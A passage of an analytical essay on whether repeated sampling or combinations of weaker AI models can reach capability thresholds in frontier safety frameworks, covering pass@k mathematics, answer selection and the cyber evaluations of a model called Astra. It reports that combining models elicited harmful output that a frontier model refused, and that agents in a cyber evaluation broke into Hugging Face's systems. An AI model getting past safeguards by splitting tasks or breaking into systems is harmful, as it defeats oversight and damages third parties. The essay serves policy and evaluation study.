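# Whether groups of weaker AI models defeat danger thresholds set for single models

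## Capability thresholds, repeated attempts and combined models

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which abilities of its models it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. The first such policy dates from September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR found that nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, such as helping a person with only basic scientific training to make a known biological weapon, at which the developer must add specified safeguards before it releases the model and sometimes before it develops the model further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls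 these rules "if-then commitments".

Developers and governments want to prevent harm, and capability is only a proxy for it. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compared three quantities that could be limited. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is easy to measure and forecast, but it is a very rough guide to danger. Risk, meaning the likelihood of a harm taken together with its severity, would be the ideal quantity, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, companies know their models while governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them, and a company that has to stay under a risk limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Capability is a better guide to danger than compute and easier to assess than risk, because evaluators can give a model tasks and score the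 results. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions.

The drawback of that choice is that it leaves everything else that determines harm out of the measurement. Koessler and colleagues mention the number and skill of the people who would misuse a model, and how well society has prepared. One could add the other models those people can use.

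The tests look at one model at a time. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, an assessment checks whether a model has any of the abilities that the developer specified in advance. A model behind the frontier usually counts as below the threshold if it scores consistently lower on the relevant benchmarks than an earlier model that the developer judged safe to release without safeguards. This comparison is a reasonable way to clear one model, but it doesn't show what ten such models could do together or what one of them could do in a thousand attempts.

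### Two claims

The worry about weaker models contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is the empirical claim that models that each fall below a threshold when tested alone can together do what the threshold describes, or that one of them can do it with enough attempts. The second is the policy claim that the threshold therefore fails in its purpose.

Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second. Suppose three models that anyone can download can together find software flaws at a level specified in some threshold. If getting them to work together takes an expert team and a large budget, a threshold meant to keep that ability from novices still serves its purpose. The threshold has a gap if a novice can do it in an afternoon for fifty dollars.

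Even then, it is not obvious what should change. Regulators could bring the weaker models under stricter rules, or a developer could argue that its new, stronger model adds little because the ability was already available. The second argument concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already make possible, so it depends on what the baseline includes. Koessler and colleagues thought it unclear whether the baseline should include existing AI systems and, if so, whether a company should count its own or only its competitors'. They also warned that if companies count the systems their competitors are expected to release, each could behave recklessly on the ground that the others will.

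### Four ways of adding models up

Weaker models can be used together in several ways. The simplest is repeated sampling, in which a single model attempts the same task many times and the user keeps any successful attempt.

A second possibility is to have each model in a pool attempt every task and count a task as solved if any attempt by any model succeeds. The share of tasks solved is the pool's coverage. An evaluator with an answer key can calculate coverage, but a user without the key still has to find out which attempt was right.

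Voting and routing are practical ways to get one answer from several models. A majority vote returns the most common answer. A router chooses a model based on the task, and a cascade starts with a cheap model and passes the task to a stronger one when confidence is low. A pool of models with such a rule is an ensemble. Because the ensemble returns an answer that one of its members gave, it cannot be right when every member is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured this ceiling across 67 models.

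Finally, a user can divide a task, giving one part to one model and the next part to another. Together the models may produce something that none could have made alone, so the ceiling on voting and routing does not apply. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) used such combinations to argue that testing models individually for misuse is inadequate, although their combinations relied on a frontier model for the difficult parts.

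### What repetition buys

Repeated sampling has a simple mathematics. Let p be the probability that a model solves a given task in one attempt, and let the attempts be independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success, known as pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a set of tasks, pass@k is the average of this quantity over the tasks. Applying the formula to the average score instead gives a different and usually much higher number.

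A model with a 2% chance of solving each task in a test will have solved about 87% of the tasks after 100 attempts at each. A model with a 4% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest has the same average score of 2%, but it will have solved only about 49% after 100 attempts, because repetition doesn't help with tasks it can never solve. A model that always solves one task in fifty and never solves the others also averages 2%, and its score stays at 2% however many attempts it gets.

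| Attempts per task | 2% on every task | 4% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 100% on one task in fifty, 0% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% | 2% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 50% | 2% |

The first two models have almost the same pass@k at ten attempts but very different pass@k at a hundred. All three models have the same average score, so an evaluator who knew only that score could not tell them apart. Their results differ because pass@k rises steeply with p when p is small and then flattens. For any given average, pass@k is therefore highest when all tasks are equally hard. Tasks in real tests are never equally hard, so putting an average score into the formula gives an upper bound on pass@k.

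The error can be large. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) looked at Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 that anyone can download, on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. On average, the model solved a problem 27% of the time. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. Using the measured solve rate for each problem instead gives 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128.

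At large k, the outcome depends on how many tasks have a success rate that is tiny but above zero, and short tests measure this poorly. On a task with p = 2%, ten attempts will all fail about 82% of the time, and the result looks exactly like that of a task the model can never do. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that learning whether the model solves a task 25% or 75% of the time adds almost nothing to a forecast for many attempts. They propose using most of the testing budget on the hardest tasks and estimating from the success counts how difficulty is spread across the whole set. They had regulators in mind as well as companies, since a model with hundreds of millions of users will get a great many attempts at anything.

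The formula assumes that every attempt is a fresh draw with the same p. Kazdan and colleagues note that this is untrue of systems that read their own error messages and try again. Such a system may do better than the formula predicts. High coverage is also no evidence of a dangerous ability when a test has so few possible answers that repeated guessing can find the right one. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values, and with about 8,000 attempts per problem it solved every one. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing covers 94% of the questions in ten attempts.

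The same arithmetic shows when a second model is worth adding. The earlier model had a 4% chance per attempt on half of the tasks. If 50 of its 100 attempts go to a second model with a 4% chance on the other half, coverage rises from 49% to 87%. If the second model has its 4% chance on the same half, coverage stays at 49%. The second model helps only if it can do tasks on which the first still fails, and evidence from real models suggests that this benefit can be small. Iyengar paired Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B, a small model from Google, on the MATH problems. Mixing them would have added about 5 percentage points if their failures had been independent, but it added only 1.6 because they mostly failed on the same problems.

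### From coverage to a usable answer

A hundred attempts that include one right answer are of little use to somebody who cannot tell which one it is. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right, from precision, the ability to pick out the right attempt. Where an automatic checker exists, such as a test suite for a program or software that verifies formal proofs, picking the right answer is easy and coverage turns directly into performance. Without one, coverage can rise much faster than performance. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 attempts on MATH problems, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but when the answer had to be selected by majority vote or by a second model trained to score answers, the best improvement in performance was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

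Voting fails on hard problems because the right answer is rare and the most common answer is wrong. Routers must select in advance a model that will succeed, and the ones Chen tried captured almost none of what a perfect chooser would have gained.

Imperfect checkers impose a limit of their own. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and also a share f of the wrong ones, and the user submits one of the accepted answers at random. Iyengar's formula then implies that the chance of success on a task, however many attempts the model makes, cannot exceed

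p / (p + f(1 − p)).

With p = 2% and a checker that passes one wrong answer in twenty, the limit is 29%, although coverage after 100 attempts would be 87%. If the checker passes only one wrong answer in a hundred, the limit rises to 67%. Rarer successes therefore require a better checker, which makes it harder to rely on many attempts by a weak model.

The limit applies to a user who can submit only one answer. Someone who can try the accepted answers one after another will eventually reach the right one, but each failure takes time and effort. How much it takes differs enormously between fields. If the goal is to make a program crash, the user knows within seconds whether an answer worked. In biology, the check may be a laboratory experiment that takes weeks and requires training, and a user who needed the model because they lacked that training may not be able to run the check at all. Evidence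 that repeated attempts work in one field therefore applies to another only to the extent that users can check answers in a similar way.

### A fair comparison

Studies of combined models often report that a pool beat the best single model. If the pool is credited with every task that any member solves, a pool that includes the strongest model cannot score lower than that model, and one lucky success on a task the strongest model failed puts it ahead. Such a result tells us nothing about weaker models. The relevant comparison is between the pool without its strongest member and the strongest model alone. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that companies' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. In those cases, the strongest model's level is a workable stand-in, because the strongest model is usually the first to cross a threshold.

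Comparisons should also give the weak and strong models the same amount of computation. Comparing a hundred attempts by a weak model with one by a strong model shows only that repetition helps, since the strong model could also have made repeated attempts. When computation is equal, the better model varies by task. Brown and colleagues held total computation fixed and compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the 70-billion-parameter version. The small model always had higher coverage on MATH and two other sets of mathematics problems, but the large one almost always did better on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems.

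Which models do best can depend on how cost is defined and on the size of the budget. Iyengar priced attempts on CodeContests in five ways, with each problem's public tests as the checker. Always using the strongest model was the best policy when the price per word of output was the same for all models or rose slowly with their size. Under the other pricing methods, it scored 0.9 percentage points below the best mix. On the MATH problems, one attempt by the 70-billion-parameter model cost about as much as eight by the small model, so a budget for four small-model attempts could not cover even one by the larger model.

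Even when both sides use the same checker, counting every answer it accepts will favor the strong model. Iyengar measured how often wrong programs passed the standard tests of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and the rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Stronger models make more plausible mistakes, so checking the accepted answers again will bring the weaker pool somewhat closer.

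## What the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test

A threshold written for one model can still account for repeated attempts if evaluators make enough of them. It can account for several models working together only if its wording allows this and someone is required to test the models together.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In a May 2026 announcement about compliance with new laws, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach. The framework's thresholds also appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied a new model in September 2026. Anthropic revises its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) more often. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, was the fifth version in less than five months. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier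 Safety Framework* in September 2025.

### What the thresholds describe

OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, and sets two levels for each. A model reaches the High level if it significantly strengthens an existing route to severe harm, and the Critical level if it opens a new one. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at the High level, and also during development for those at the Critical level. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. It has none for cyberattacks.

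In shortened form, the thresholds that concern weapons and cyberattacks are these:

| Threshold | Ability | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the making of a threat without human help | None named |
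| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Removes bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, by automating either whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | "Existing" bottlenecks, with no year |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | None named |
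| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | None named |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replaces the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | Best AI models of 2023 |

OpenAI writes about "the model", sometimes with tools attached. Anthropic also seems to mean single models, although its phrase "AI systems", read literally, could cover several models working together. Its threshold for novel weapons concerns what a team could accomplish "using the model", and it promises separate evidence about each model when it reports on whether its models have crossed a threshold.

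Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to measuring combined capability. Anthropic will consider it crossed if "our models", in the plural, could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also consider it crossed if AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. This second condition depends only on the outcome, however many models produced it. These policies therefore already include a threshold that counts several models together, though so far only for research.

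Anthropic's thresholds are also less binding than OpenAI's. They are part of its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It does commit on its own to keeping or improving its current protections against known weapons. It doesn't specify which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it asks developers whose models have crossed one to make "a strong argument" that their models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

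Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It defines the levels for misuse by uplift, meaning how much a model helps someone who wants to do harm. A model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The cyber level is similar. Google DeepMind, too, applies these levels to single models.

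### How hard the evaluators try

OpenAI's evaluators are supposed to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of a model. OpenAI says they test the model at its most capable settings, in a version that almost never refuses, and with the best scaffolds available at the time. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory and retries. If OpenAI plans to release a model's parameters, the evaluators should also train it further for the task, because an attacker could do the same. OpenAI still regards the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound, since scaffolds and other techniques keep improving.

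By this standard, evaluators should sample a model repeatedly, because a patient attacker would make many attempts. But the framework doesn't specify how many attempts to make, and the tests of Astra used few. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. OpenAI pooled five attempts at each flaw and gave full credit if any of them took control of the engine. On SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out how programs function without seeing their source code, Astra's pass@4 (the share of tasks solved in at least one of four attempts) was 99.2%, compared with 68.7% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

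"Lower bound" accurately describes the result, because five attempts reveal little about rare successes and what an attacker could do with a thousand attempts remains largely unmeasured.

Even with few attempts, a model's result depends on whether the score counts exercises solved at least once or averages success over all attempts. The security company Irregular gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol ten long attack exercises. According to OpenAI, Astra solved nine at least once and Sol six. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 59% for Astra and 27% for Sol. So Sol, the older model, solved about as large a share of the exercises in several tries as Astra did in an average attempt. Ten exercises allow only a rough comparison, however, and Astra also gained from repetition.

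The tests also cover division of labor, but only among copies of one model. In OpenAI's longest cyber tests, Astra could delegate parts of the problem to up to 64 subagents, which were additional instances of the same model.

Anthropic leaves the choice of evaluations to its periodic reports. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N, in which a model produces several answers and the evaluator keeps the best. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have made its models look much weaker than they were, and it began tracking such gaps. Google DeepMind also aims to give models suitable scaffolding, so that its tests cover the systems people are likely to build with them. All three companies thus accept in principle that tests should account for retries and scaffolds, but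 evaluators decide how many retries to include.

### Which models come up for testing

OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks existing safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model that it plans to release and any agent that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only employees use it. It also includes an existing model whose circumstances change significantly, for instance because OpenAI makes its parameters public. A smaller model derived from one that stayed below the High threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability. This rule is sensible for the smaller model taken alone, but it means that nobody has to assess what that model adds to the others already in circulation.

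Anthropic assesses more of its models at once, in a Risk Report published every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly deployed models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic therefore revisits older models after better scaffolds have appeared, which a single test before release would not allow. But the report still assesses models individually, and Anthropic expects to discuss similar models together only to avoid repetition. Each report also includes an overall risk assessment, which could cover combinations of models, but Anthropic hasn't committed to examining them.

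None of the three companies commits to testing its model together with a competitor's, or to testing a group of competitors' models without its own. Evaluations that use other developers' models as specialized tools are partial exceptions. In one biology evaluation, Astra had to predict which mutations would appear as a virus that infects bacteria evolved alongside small rings of bacterial DNA. OpenAI gave it access to ESM, Evo and Boltz, families of biology models made elsewhere. An evaluator can learn from this whether Astra crosses a threshold with those tools. No company is responsible for testing whether a few freely available general models would cross it with the same tools.

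Jones and colleagues argue against testing models one at a time because they found that combinations of models produced harmful material, such as insecure code and manipulative posts, far more often than the same models did individually. The frontier model they used refused harmful requests, so the result is better evidence of a gap in its safeguards than of weak models reaching a capability that none of them had alone.

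### What a fixed baseline does

OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. It tracks an ability only if people could not cause the harm, at that scale or cost, with existing tools (such as those available in 2021) and without frontier AI.

A hypothetical example shows why the date matters. Suppose that 5% of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with the tools of 2021, that three successive models raise the figure to 15%, 25% and 35%, and that an evaluator sets the threshold at an increase of 25 percentage points. If the evaluator compares each model with the one before it, each adds only ten points and none reaches the threshold. Compared with the 2021 tools, the third model adds 30 points and exceeds it. The fixed date also prevents a developer from arguing that a new model is below the threshold because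 free models already give the same help.

Fixing the baseline at a set date doesn't solve the problem of combined models, because it doesn't determine what else a novice may use alongside the model being tested. Suppose a novice had a 5% chance of success in 2021. Any one of three models would raise that chance to 20%, and all three together would raise it to 40%. Each model adds 15 points to the 2021 baseline and passes. The three together add 35, but no evaluator has measured the combination.

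An old baseline also becomes less informative over time. If dozens of models give more help than the tools of 2021 did, a comparison with 2021 cannot show which release made the difference. That limitation may be acceptable for the sake of caution, but a developer deciding whether stricter safeguards on one new model would prevent anything must also compare the model with what people can use today.

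Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. It includes whatever a skilled team could achieve by combining those models. The wording doesn't specify whether the team may use today's scaffolds. If today's scaffolds are allowed, every improvement in scaffolding raises the baseline and makes a new model's contribution look smaller, even though the baseline models are still those of 2023.

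Most of the thresholds don't specify a baseline year. A model crosses OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold if it has a specified ability, whatever other models can do. The High cyber threshold is more ambiguous because it refers to removing "existing bottlenecks". If a group of free models had already removed a bottleneck, a developer could argue that its new model no longer removes anything. Specifying a baseline year would rule out that argument, as it does for biology.

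Even where a threshold names a baseline, the tests may not use it. OpenAI's four main tests of whether Astra reached the High level in biology compared the model's scores with those of experts and did not use the threshold's baseline, the tools available in 2021. For one test, a set of 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, OpenAI set the bar at 31%, roughly the score of the 80th-percentile expert, and Astra scored 56%. Astra passed three of the four bars, one of them only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised that score from 63% to 90%. Based on these results, OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution. A study in which novices do laboratory work with and without the model would test the threshold directly, and OpenAI says further studies of this kind may change its conclusion.

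One of the biology tests that OpenAI is retiring did compare Astra with a tool people can already use, the free design program Ledidi. The task was to design DNA sequences that bind strongly to certain proteins. OpenAI's threshold was winning 90% of the comparisons, and Astra won 11%. This is good evidence that Astra adds little to Ledidi at that task. But Astra's users can also use Ledidi, so the low score doesn't show that they lack the ability to design such sequences.

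### Competitors' models and marginal risk

Under these frameworks, companies consider other developers' models mostly at a later stage, when deciding what safeguards are necessary. OpenAI's marginal risk clause says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

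Taken literally, this clause applies when one developer's system has the dangerous capability, so it doesn't cover a group of weaker models. OpenAI's separate review of baseline risk likewise considers outside models that have "crossed the capability thresholds". If three freely available models could do what the High threshold describes only by working together, none of them would count.

However, the condition about overall risk is hard to meet without measuring such groups. To know that weaker safeguards would add no meaningful risk, OpenAI would need to know what an attacker can already do with everything else available. Comparing its model with one competitor's model would not be enough, because an attacker might use the competitor's model for most of the work and OpenAI's for the step that the competitor's cannot do. Weaker safeguards at OpenAI would then add a great deal of risk.

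Anthropic defines marginal risk more broadly, as the argument that its own systems pose relatively little risk given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. Those other systems don't have to be above a threshold, so the combined ability of several weak ones could count. When Anthropic relies partly on this argument while the risk from such systems across the industry is high, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of going ahead and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also oversees the policy. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant, even if its marginal contribution is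 small.

Anthropic argues for taking competitors into account because a company that pauses alone doesn't stop the others, and the developers with the weakest protections might then set the pace of development. Google DeepMind similarly presents its mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry. They would protect society only if all relevant organizations adopted similar measures.

But under this argument, the combined ability of weaker models can help a company justify releasing a stronger model with looser safeguards, while no clause requires anyone to treat the weaker models more strictly because of it. Koessler and colleagues' warning about companies that each point to the others applies more strongly here, because a company could point to a group of models for which no single competitor is responsible.

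### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level in any category. The company's initial finding, published on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), was only that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It based this on expert judgment and a few days of internal evaluations. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent.

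OpenAI had already slowed some training because agents running one of its cyber evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and a longer delay to the largest planned run. OpenAI restarted a large run on August 28. On September 1, *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra meets the threshold, whereas OpenAI had previously said that it could not rule this out. The company released the model two days later with safeguards it considered sufficient.

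In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, and it was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Instead, it judged Astra by the old thresholds and worked out those safeguards during August, while smaller-scale work on the model continued. On August 18 it promised to develop the framework further. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its safety practices for training.

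The evidence for the finding came partly from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but partly from memory. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw that the evaluators had given it, then recalled a different known flaw and used it to attack the engine. OpenAI therefore assembled a set of 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. It reports that on this set Astra took control of the engine much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws.

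The tests on real products bear more directly on the threshold. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some usual protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Within 12 hours, Astra also found a way to gain privileges it should not have had on a hardened operating system.

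Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the seven hardest. OpenAI notes that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The threshold requires unknown flaws of every severity in "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI has described two successes of its own, so the finding depends on judgment as well as scores. The framework permits this because it requires OpenAI to weigh all the available evidence, including how sound the tests are.

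To assess a group of weaker models this way, testers would have to connect the models, give them days of computing time and have experts check their output. The published cyber tests compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on its own and include no such group. Astra succeeded at ten of 22 attack challenges built around software like that in OpenAI's own systems, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at one. It is unknown how much of that gap GPT-5.6 Sol would have closed with more attempts or with help from a second model with different strengths.

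## Repeated sampling from a weaker model on coding tasks

Coding suits a weak model that makes many attempts, because a computer can run each program and check within minutes whether it passes a set of tests. In 2024 Brown and colleagues tested repeated sampling on competition programming, formal proofs, two sets of math problems and SWE-bench Lite. SWE-bench Lite consists of 300 issues, or problem reports, from open-source Python projects. A model solves an issue by editing the project's code so that certain tests pass.

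The open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 separate attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, using a scaffold that let it search and edit code. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. The model could not learn from one attempt to the next. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each, and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. The best single-attempt score at the time was 43%, from a system that combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

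The weak model was also cheap, at least for small numbers of attempts. Five attempts per issue solved 29.6% of issues for $10.80. In the same scaffold, one attempt per issue by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51, and one by GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. But the 56% result took 250 attempts per issue, which would cost about $540 at the same price per attempt. That would have paid for ten attempts per issue by Claude, which Brown and colleagues didn't run.

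Repeated sampling did not help every model. On CodeContests, Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000, but none of the eight models in the older Pythia family solved any with 10,000 attempts.

### Why coverage rises smoothly

Brown and colleagues found that they could often describe coverage c after k attempts with the curve

c ≈ exp(a·k^b),

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. Coverage then climbs toward 100% more and more slowly. Drawn through the SWE-bench Lite scores at one and 250 attempts, such a curve has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21, and it predicts 27% at five attempts, not far from the measured 29.6%. The fit was worse elsewhere, particularly for formal proofs.

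The shape is odd at first sight. On any one task the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially, so one might expect coverage to shoot up and then stop. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the slow climb to differences between tasks. Suppose that success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is then

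∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1),

or 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. Easy tasks drop out almost at once. After k attempts, most of what remains has a success rate below roughly 1/k, and the number of such tasks falls only gradually as k grows.

More generally, if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(s−1), the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to k^(−s). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions. A small s means many tasks have tiny success rates.

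*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalyzed Brown and colleagues' runs and estimated a small exponent s of 0.12 for SWE-bench Lite, compared with 0.34 for a small Llama model on HumanEval. Halving the share of unsolved issues takes about 320 times as many attempts at 0.12, but only about eight times as many at 0.34. Solving one particular hard issue may therefore take a very long time. Prospects are better for someone who would accept a solution to any of several hundred issues, since *More Bang for the Buck* reached the same coverage for between one eighteenth and one thirty-eighth of the cost by distributing attempts among the issues differently.

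### Choosing a patch without the tests

The 56% counts an issue as solved if any of the 250 patches passes the benchmark's tests. Those tests include ones that the developers wrote for their own fix, so a person with an unsolved issue usually wouldn't have them. On the math problems, selecting answers by voting or with a scoring model gained almost nothing beyond 100 attempts, but the attempts included soundly reasoned solutions that a better selector could have picked. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions to grade-school problems and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, even on problems that the model rarely solved.

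Later work has tried selecting among a model's attempts at coding tasks. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt solved 67% of the issues, and at least one of eight attempts was correct for 79%. They then had models criticize the patches and compare them in pairs, without access to the grading tests. The patches chosen this way solved 76.4% of the issues, which achieved more than three-quarters of the gain possible with perfect selection.

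That is a good result by the field's standards. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), the best selector closed only about half the gap between picking one of eight attempts at random and picking perfectly, though it saved computation by judging attempts before they finished. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports gains of 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points on three versions of SWE-bench when a model made three attempts and checked them itself.

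The gain from repeated sampling depends on the selector, the method used to choose among the attempts. *SWE-World* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 55% to 68.2% when a model trained to predict test results chose among eight attempts. With two other selectors, the score reached at most 59.6%. The gain also depends on the information available to the selector. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested theirs on a fixed set of patches by another model, Qwen3.6-27B. It recovered 24% of the possible gain, and 40% when it had access to the rest of the project's code.

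Selecting the most typical patches from a pool of candidates works badly. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) had ten small open models each propose ten fixes for each of 525 bugs in Java projects, then selected ten of the hundred candidates per bug for testing. For 205 bugs, at least one of the hundred passed the tests. Selecting the ten candidates that most resembled the others found a passing fix for only 25 of those bugs, fewer than the weakest model fixed alone. Deliberately selecting ten varied candidates found one for 164. The models often made the same mistake, so selecting for similarity mostly picked common errors.

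### Wrong programs that pass

Programs can pass tests and still be wrong, because tests miss some errors. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, took programs that had passed the ordinary tests of two benchmarks of short programming problems and ran them through much larger sets of tests. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that turned out to be wrong.

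This is compatible with Iyengar's finding that tests let through a larger share of GPT-4o's mistakes than of Vicuna-7B's. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass. Out of 1,000 programs by the weak model, 100 right ones and 45 wrong ones pass, so 31% of the passing programs are wrong. Out of 1,000 by the strong model, 900 right ones and 30 wrong ones pass, so 3% are wrong.

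More attempts don't lower that 31%, so no number of attempts lets the weak model match the strong model's 90% on its first attempt. Stricter checking therefore usually lowers the score of a weak model with many attempts more than that of a strong one, even though the strong model's mistakes are harder to catch.

Stroebl and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that a user accepts. With this penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computing was free, and for some weak models it was zero. This result applies to a company that would ship the bug, but a user who can discard a faulty program without loss has much less reason to stop sampling.

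SWE-bench has the same weakness. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that patches can pass all the developers' tests and still be incorrect, and that running only some of the tests inflates scores. Brown and colleagues found that 34 of the 300 issues had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same patch. They ran those tests 11 times and used the majority result, and the overall trend was the same when they excluded the 34 issues.

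### Do weak models still catch up?

Both the weaker and the stronger models have improved greatly since 2024. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models, with nine-billion-parameter models that can run on a consumer device. Each model made 32 attempts at every task in two benchmarks, TBLite (100 tasks) and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks). The tasks involve using a command line, for instance to configure a system or repair a code repository.

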